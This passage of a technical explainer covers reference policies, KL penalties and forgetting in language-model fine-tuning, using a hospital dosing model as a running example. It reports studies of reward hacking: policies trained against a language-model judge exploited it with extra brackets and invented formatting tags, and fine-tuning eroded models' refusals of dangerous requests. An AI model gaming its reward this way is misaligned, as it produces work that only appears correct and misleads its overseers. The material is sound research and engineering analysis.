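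| Model | After SFT | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, none of the fixed β values tested matched the resets. Another approach kept the original reference but lowered the penalty weight to β/2 in the second stage, β/3 in the third and so on, which gives each stage the same theoretical optimum as resetting would. This did better than a constant β but worse than resets. Of two runs with similar scores from the second reward model, the one with resets scored much higher with the gold model.

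Their explanation is that a reward model's errors often form sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer raises its score a lot. Within each stage, the gradient jumped and then shrank, mostly after the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, small changes to the policy's weights affected the reward less, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. Long stages may therefore let the policy settle in a flatter region where the scores are more trustworthy, and the next stage starts from there. This could also explain why TR-DPO gained so little in their tests, since DPO has no separate reward model with peaks to avoid.

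The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which text doesn't have. It also doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. For example, if the hospital's reward model overrated a common dosing error however the answer was worded, the policy could converge on that error.

The advantage of resets also disappeared on a second task, answering general instructions. The fixed reference scored 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with three sizes of Qwen 2.5, and resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%. Penalizing the size of the gradient directly, without a reference, did best at all three sizes, scoring 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. If sharp peaks are the main problem, resets address it only indirectly and use a lot of compute.

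### A better reference or a closer one?

An updated reference is usually a better model than the original, so its quality alone might explain the gains. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a form of DPO in which the policy generates new answers during training and a reward model labels them. The paper's method, also called BPO, uses whichever copy of the policy generated the answers as the reference. This preserves DPO's usual assumption that the reference generated the data. The table shows win rates against human summaries of Reddit posts for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

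| Answers used in training | Reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set from the SFT model | SFT model | 72.0% |
| New answers at every step | SFT model | 77.2% |
| New answers at every step | Copy that wrote the answers | 89.5% |

They then trained a model with BPO until it stopped improving and used it as the fixed reference for a fresh run on new answers. This reference was far better than the SFT model, but the run still did clearly worse than BPO. Staying close to the policy that generated the current data therefore mattered more than the reference's quality. But the same reward model labelled the preference pairs and judged the results, so these tests couldn't distinguish better answers from ones that exploited the reward model's flaws.

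BPO was also unstable. It trains small add-on matrices, leaving the model's main weights unchanged. With one set of these matrices, performance collapsed within about 40 steps. Using a moving-average reference did not prevent the collapse, but training five sets and merging them did.

Collecting new labels at every step would be impractical for the hospital, but BPO also improved with one extra round of labelling. With the same total number of pairs, two rounds raised the win rate from 72.0% to 80.2%. The hospital could train the model on 5,000 pairs compared by its pharmacists, then have them compare 5,000 pairs of answers from the improved model, which would serve as the next reference.

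### How far resets let the policy move

A strong penalty in every stage can seem safer than it is. The table shows the dosing example over five stages at β = 0.5, starting from the base reference. The correct dose again gets a reward of 1, and the other answers get 0. Divergences are in nats.

| Stage | Probability of the correct dose | Divergence from the stage's reference | Divergence from the base model |
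|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.46 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.16 | 6.43 |

The policy never moves more than half a nat from its current reference but finishes 6.4 nats from the base model. With one fixed reference, the divergence can't exceed the earlier limit of Δr/β. After k complete stages, the limit on the distance from the original model is k times as large, so it grows without bound as the number of resets increases. In this example, the extra freedom leads to the right dose. With the faulty reward from the earlier example, which gives incoherent text 1.2 points, the same five stages would raise the share of incoherent answers from 55% after the first stage to 99.9% after the last.

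The hospital model's refusals are at risk in a similar way. If the first stage makes the model slightly more willing to answer dangerous requests, resetting the reference makes that weakened behaviour the new standard, and the penalty then discourages the policy from regaining its old caution. If the general model stays the reference throughout, the standard for refusals does not change.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that a penalty towards the base model preserves only behaviour that the base model already had. This is a drawback of keeping the original reference in an unfamiliar domain, because an updated reference would protect dosing skills that the policy learned halfway through training, while the original doesn't.

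The hospital could protect both by keeping the general model as a second reference. Suppose each reset uses the latest policy for 80% of the penalty and the general model for the other 20%. By the geometric-mean formula in the previous section, each stage then keeps only 80% of the earlier stages' accumulated push towards high reward and adds r/β of its own. The total push can never exceed 5r/β, however many resets follow, so the policy can't pass the optimum for a fixed general reference at one-fifth of β. At β = 0.5, that is the limit for a single run at 0.1. The second reference gives the policy less freedom to move, and the limit is useful only if the reward is reliable enough for a β of 0.1. Even without a second reference, the hospital should measure the divergence from the general model throughout training.

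### Correcting the policy's answers

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model but uses it to correct the policy's answers. The original model makes the smallest correction it can to each answer, or repeats the answer unchanged if it finds no error. The policy then trains to imitate the corrected version if that version earns a higher reward. This puts almost no constraint on good answers, even those the original model would have been very unlikely to write.

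With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training with a KL penalty towards the original model plateaued, training with no constraint eventually collapsed, and training with the refiner kept improving. However, the setup favoured the refiner, because Ma and colleagues deliberately chose a learning rate at which the run with the KL penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the penalty to stabilize it.

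On four coding tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 25.2% before training, 29.3% after training with a standard method called DAPO, and 33.0% with the refiner. Ma and colleagues report a 30.8% relative gain over the starting model. The relative gain over DAPO is about 13%, and training took 48% longer.

How much the refiner helps in an unfamiliar domain depends on what is wrong with the answers. The hospital's general chat model could repair a garbled sentence, but it couldn't correct a renal dose if it hadn't learned the right one. It might even replace a specialist's correct dose with the usual textbook one. The policy would then learn the textbook dose if the reward model mistakenly scored it higher.

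### Training without a reference

When the reference strongly favours the wrong kind of output, one option is to remove it. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024) argue for this in image generators in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*. They describe two kinds of "reference mismatch", one where the preferred images are far from what the reference would produce and one where the rejected images are. In the first case, the reference misranks the pairs, which weakens DPO as described earlier.

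Hong and colleagues' method, MaPO, has two terms. One trains the model to reproduce the preferred images. The other widens the gap between the model's own scores for the preferred and rejected images, and its effect weakens once the gap is large enough. To test MaPO, they built datasets in which the preferred images were cartoons or pixel art and the rejected ones were realistic, and another in which the rejected images were sexual. GPT-4o preferred MaPO's images at least 73% of the time over those from SFT or from a version of DPO for image models. On a general preference dataset, MaPO trained in 14.5% less time than that version of DPO.

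These results apply only loosely to the hospital. The image model had itself produced the cartoons in the training data when prompted for them, so it already had the skill and only needed a new default style. Teaching renal dosing to a chat model that lacks that knowledge is harder. A tougher comparison for MaPO would be to adapt the image model to cartoons first and then use the adapted copy as the reference, as is usual with text. In Liu and colleagues' tests on language models, described earlier, deleting the reference from the DPO loss made the results worse.

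Training without a KL penalty has become common in reinforcement learning for reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent models trained this way on tasks with rule-based rewards. Such runs still limit the size of each update, and many skip prompts on which the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. *Scaling Up RL* keeps a small penalty and argues that dropping it mainly suits models that have only been pretrained. Its starting model could already reason coherently, and the penalty helped keep that model's answers varied.

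Whether the penalty is needed depends heavily on the reward. In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems. In some runs a program checked the final answer, and in others a small language model judged it after being given the correct answer. The table shows the share of test problems the models solved correctly.

| Reward from | Model | Before training | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
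|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With a program checking the answers, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and held back the smaller one. With the language-model judge and no penalty, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, with accuracy falling from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policies trained this way learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these runs, and the larger model's results come from single runs, but its drop in accuracy is too large to dismiss as noise.

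Training with a checkable reward can still make a model worse at some problems. On a harder set of maths problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without regularization kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest.

A correct reward also doesn't protect anything it doesn't measure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with β at zero, the objective doesn't refer to the base model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting. If correct answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, every policy that is always correct has the same score, whether it writes clear explanations or can no longer write in sentences. In principle, even a tiny penalty for departing from the reference distinguishes between these policies. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct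 ones in the same proportions as the reference.

The hospital could reasonably drop the penalty for dose calculations, where a program can compare the final number with a known answer. The penalty matters much more for written explanations, which a reward model scores. If the training prompts include no dangerous requests, neither reward would reflect a decline in the model's refusals.

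## Measurements of forgetting after repeated fine-tuning

Next year the hospital may want the same model to advise on children's doses, and the year after that on chemotherapy. Each round of training can weaken general abilities such as following instructions or writing code, make the model more willing to answer dangerous requests, and make it forget answers it learned earlier in the same run. No single reference prevents all three, and much of the damage can happen during SFT, before any penalty applies.

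### General abilities and distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models, some with SFT and some with GRPO. The GRPO runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

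The GRPO models learned the new tasks and kept nearly all their old abilities. The SFT models reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more, especially in maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop elsewhere.

The best predictor of forgetting was the forward divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π) between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task. Trainers can measure it without any data from the old tasks. To compare predictors over many complete training runs, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to recognize both clothing and handwritten digits. They trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

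| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Size of the weight changes | 34% to 58% |
| Change in internal activations | 52% to 55% |

Forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues call it the only consistent predictor, but reverse KL was nearly as good in the digit test. The usual penalty, which uses reverse KL, therefore limits roughly the right quantity.

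These are correlations, but two further tests support a causal reading. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which fully correct set of labels was closest to the original network, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on what the model learns to produce than on the training algorithm.

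Reinforcement learning usually keeps a model closer to the original because it trains on the model's own answers. On the chemistry questions, two methods that trained on answers sampled from the model changed it less than two that used fixed answers. Learning from wrong answers as well as right ones made little difference.

Suppose the general model gives a correct dosing answer in 10% of its replies, recommending a smaller dose in 6% and a longer interval between doses in 4%. Reinforcement learning that rewards correctness raises these shares proportionally, to 60% and 40%, which leaves the policy 2.3 nats from the original in reverse KL. If the pharmacists always recommend the longer interval, SFT on their answers moves the model 3.2 nats. If they also use a house format, and the general model would give that recommendation in that format once in 10,000 replies, the distance is 9.2 nats.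 All three policies are always correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-correct policy closest to the original.

This is a problem for the usual recipe of SFT followed by preference training. The adapted copy may already have lost general abilities when the hospital makes it the reference. If every later prompt is about dosing, the penalty won't restore them. If the trainers add general prompts to a reinforcement-learning run, the penalty on those prompts hinders recovery because it discourages the model from moving away from the damaged copy.

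The hospital could reduce the initial damage by sampling answers from the general model and using only the correct ones for SFT. Of all the distributions that are always correct, the accepted answers follow the one closest to the general model's. But this method, too, works only if the model is sometimes right. The same condition limits how far the results in *RL's Razor* apply to unfamiliar domains, since GRPO could have learned the paper's tasks only if the model already succeeded at them occasionally. Shenfeld and colleagues also leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

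### Loss of safety behaviour

A model can keep its benchmark scores and still become less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared general Qwen3 models with II-Medical models fine-tuned from them. Higher scores on this test indicate a safer model.

| Size | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 |

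The developers of the smaller medical model used SFT and then reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which stage did the damage.

Medical training doesn't always have this effect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the UltraMedical models were safer than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. It attributes the lower safety to training on clinical questions, which rewards compliance and can weaken refusals. Non-medical training can also make models less safe. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral models succeeded more often after fine-tuning on school maths, sentiment classification or code.

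These measurements are noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. The hospital should repeat each training run a few times before deciding that one reference preserves refusals better than another.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether forgetting increases with divergence from the model before fine-tuning. They gave five models of up to 32 billion parameters the same safety training, then fine-tuned them on school maths with a wide range of settings. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the divergence grew. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token, or 30 nats over a 100-token answer. Larger models lost less in these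 tests, but the larger II-Medical model lost more, so size alone is poor protection against forgetting.

### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

Sabbaghi and colleagues propose changing the earlier stage of training, so that safety survives whatever later trainers do. Their method, FRPO, looks for a policy whose nearby policies also earn high rewards. For each candidate, it considers the policy with the lowest average reward within a fixed KL distance. That worst case multiplies each answer's probability by exp(−r/λ) and rescales, which is the optimal-policy formula with the reward's sign reversed and λ in place of β. FRPO therefore maximizes

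−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

With a very large λ, the first term is the average reward. A smaller λ gives more weight to the worst answers. Suppose one model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise complies, for a reward of 0. Another always refuses clumsily, for a reward of 0.9. The first has the higher average, but at λ = 0.2 its first term is only 0.58, compared with 0.90 for the second. The worst-case model near the first one complies 89% of the time.

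Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either GRPO or FRPO. After further SFT on general instructions or school maths, the FRPO models refused harmful requests more often than the GRPO models. The FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% on the maths test and the GRPO version 55.5%, so the difference in refusals wasn't due to FRPO models learning less. FRPO protected the behaviour that its reward measured, but it didn't protect coding. Coding scores fell to 24.4% in both versions, from 31.1% with FRPO and 32.3% with GRPO.

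The trade-off was less favourable when the later stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness. The settings that best preserved safety produced slightly smaller gains in helpfulness. Answers also grew longer during this stage, which made the harmful ones more detailed.

In another test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths and then fine-tuned it on code.

| Method used for maths | Maths, before and after code training | Coding, before and after |
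|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0%, 42.3% | 57.1%, 62.5% |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0%, 64.5% | 57.9%, 62.4% |

The table shows the best of seven values of λ, picked on the same maths test, so it slightly overstates FRPO's performance. Still, FRPO finished at least 11 points above GRPO at every tested value from 0.1 to 4.

The hospital can't redo the general model's original safety training, but it could use FRPO when it trains for kidney failure, so that the next round, on children's doses, does less harm to the model. It would still have to choose a reference for that round.

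### Successes lost within one run

A model can also forget while its average score is rising. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* separates the two movements. Let m(q, t) be the chance that the model answers question q correctly in one attempt at checkpoint t, and let m*(q, t) be its best value up to then. Averaged over questions,

attained gain = m*(q, t) − m(q, 0)

unrecovered loss = m*(q, t) − m(q, t)

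The net improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. A question that rises from 10% to 60% and then falls to 35% has an attained gain of 50 points and an unrecovered loss of 25, for a net improvement of 25 points.

GRPO gets no signal from questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, so the questions that drive training change as the model improves. Updates on the current questions can then undo earlier successes. To test the effect of order alone, the researchers saved correct answers from reinforcement-learning runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six settings. For one Llama model on coding, the loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. The results were similar when the researchers put back questions the model had been answering perfectly,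 so their absence isn't the whole cause.

They then tried replay. The trainer stores the policy's correct answers and, at each step, trains the policy to imitate a sample of them, favouring answers to questions it rarely gets right. The table compares ordinary GRPO, without a KL penalty, to GRPO plus replay.

| Task and model | Training | Correct in one attempt | Correct within 64 attempts | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
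|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | None | 23.7% | 77.3% | – | – |
| | GRPO | 34.4% | 68.8% | 28.2 | 17.5 |
| | With replay | 41.3% | 75.5% | 22.1 | 4.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | None | 32.2% | 84.8% | – | – |
| | GRPO | 63.0% | 70.3% | 38.7 | 7.9 |
| | With replay | 65.2% | 83.7% | 37.1 | 4.1 |

On a set of letter-for-digit puzzles, the difference was far larger. GRPO stopped improving at 31.8% because the model could no longer produce correct answers to puzzles it had once solved, which left nothing to reward. With replay, it reached 58.6%. Unrecovered loss was lower without replay, at 0.2 points against 1.7, because a model that stops learning early has less to forget, so this measure is misleading unless the gain is reported with it.

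The researchers also tried a KL penalty towards the base model, at β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. On maths, both penalties slowed learning and left more unrecovered loss than replay, and neither matched replay's accuracy in one attempt or in 64. On coding, where the base models could already solve 81% to 86% of the problems within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty kept most of that coverage but sharply reduced how much the model learned.

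The dosing example shows why a fixed reference is better at keeping old answers than new ones. Suppose the general model answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time, and training raises this to 60%. The policy's divergence from the reference is then about 3.5 nats. If later updates lower the accuracy to 5%, the divergence falls to 0.15 nats, so forgetting the answer reduces the penalty. At 5%, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer about two times in three. In those groups the reward gives no signal, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards 0.1%.

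The general model already refuses dangerous requests, so losing those refusals raises the penalty, provided that the training prompts include such requests. But resetting the reference would protect the new dosing answer only if the reset came before the model forgot it.

### A different reference for each kind of prompt

Several groups have used on-policy distillation to test the idea, raised earlier, of relying on the original model for general prompts and on the adapted copy for domain prompts. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and a frozen teacher assigns a probability to each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher acts as a reference policy, and the method amounts to a reverse-KL penalty with no reward.

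*Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) initializes the student from the domain-adapted model. A frozen copy of that model is the teacher on domain prompts, and the original model is the teacher on general prompts. The table gives average scores on 13 general benchmarks and on tests of each domain.

| Model | Role-play: general | Role-play: domain | Medicine: general | Medicine: domain |
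|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| After domain training | 41.1 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 61.0 |
| Basic two-teacher method | 52.1 | 42.9 | 51.8 | 60.8 |
| Improved version | 54.4 | 45.0 | 55.9 | 61.0 |

(The paper prints 41.2 where the table has 42.9, but its four component scores average 42.9.)

The basic method recovered about 70% of the loss in general ability in role-play but only 20% in medicine. The damage in medicine was also uneven, which the average obscures. After medical training, general knowledge rose slightly, from 84.7 to 85.8 on one test, while instruction following fell from 84.7 to 49.0. The basic method left instruction following at 48.1, and the improved version brought it back to 71.5.

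In the role-play tests, nearly all of the improved version's advantage in general ability came from sampling more varied answers and keeping the most informative ones. A student model seldom produces what it has forgotten, so the original model can rarely reinforce it. The sampling trap therefore also blocks the recovery of old skills.

*Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found that the two teachers' updates also mostly pointed in opposing directions. Taking three general steps and then one domain step, instead of mixing the two, raised the general average by only 0.4 points in role-play and 1.4 in medicine, so the conflict may not do much harm.

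Neither group measured refusals. Chen, Ou and colleagues trained their medical student model from II-Medical-8B, the smaller medical model that *JMedEthicBench* rated less safe than its general counterpart. The student's recovery in coding and instruction following is therefore no evidence that it went back to refusing dangerous requests. The hospital would have to include such requests among the general prompts and test refusals separately.

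It would also have to decide which teacher handles each prompt. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids domain labels by measuring, at each token, how far each specialist departs from a shared reference. Specialists depart more within their own domains on average, so the method gives more weight to larger departures. In one setting, it came close to the method that uses labels. But a large departure shows where fine-tuning changed a model, possibly for the worse. If fine-tuning had made the hospital's copy more willing to discuss lethal doses, the method could favour that copy on those questions.

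Other projects apply the idea at different stages. *RAFT* (2026) uses the original model as a teacher during domain fine-tuning to limit the damage as it happens. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) trains one model on several tasks together and reports that it keeps its general abilities, whereas SFT on one task after another loses both general abilities and performance on earlier tasks. Nvidia has also applied the approach to a large commercial model, using more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

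### A KL penalty compared with replay

A KL penalty towards the original model needs no old data, but the trainers have to run a second model on every sampled answer. Replay needs no second model, and the stored answers don't have to be sampled again, but training on them adds work. In most of the *Endogenous Forgetting* runs, each step used half as many stored answers as fresh ones.

The data is often the harder requirement to meet. The developers of the e-commerce model in *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) could not replay the original model's training text because it was proprietary, so they used that model as a teacher on general prompts. Liu, Ou and colleagues add that general data must be mixed into domain training in the right proportion, because too little fails to preserve general abilities and too much weakens the specialization.

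Trainers can sometimes replay a model's behaviour without its old answers. Sabbaghi and colleagues had the safety-trained models generate new answers to 5% of their safety prompts, then added these to the maths data. Combining this with FRPO preserved safety better than the GRPO versions did. The hospital could do the same with the general model's refusals of a few hundred dangerous requests.

Imitating a model's own answers approximates a forward-KL penalty on the replayed prompts. Replay is therefore better suited to preventing forgetting than the usual reverse-KL penalty, but it protects only the behaviour its examples cover. A penalty on general prompts can preserve behaviour missing from those examples, but it can also preserve the original model's mistakes.

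Replay is also easier to correct. When kidney guidance changes, the hospital can delete the old doses from its stored answers, but a reference policy adapted to the old guidance would keep penalizing the new doses until the hospital replaced it.
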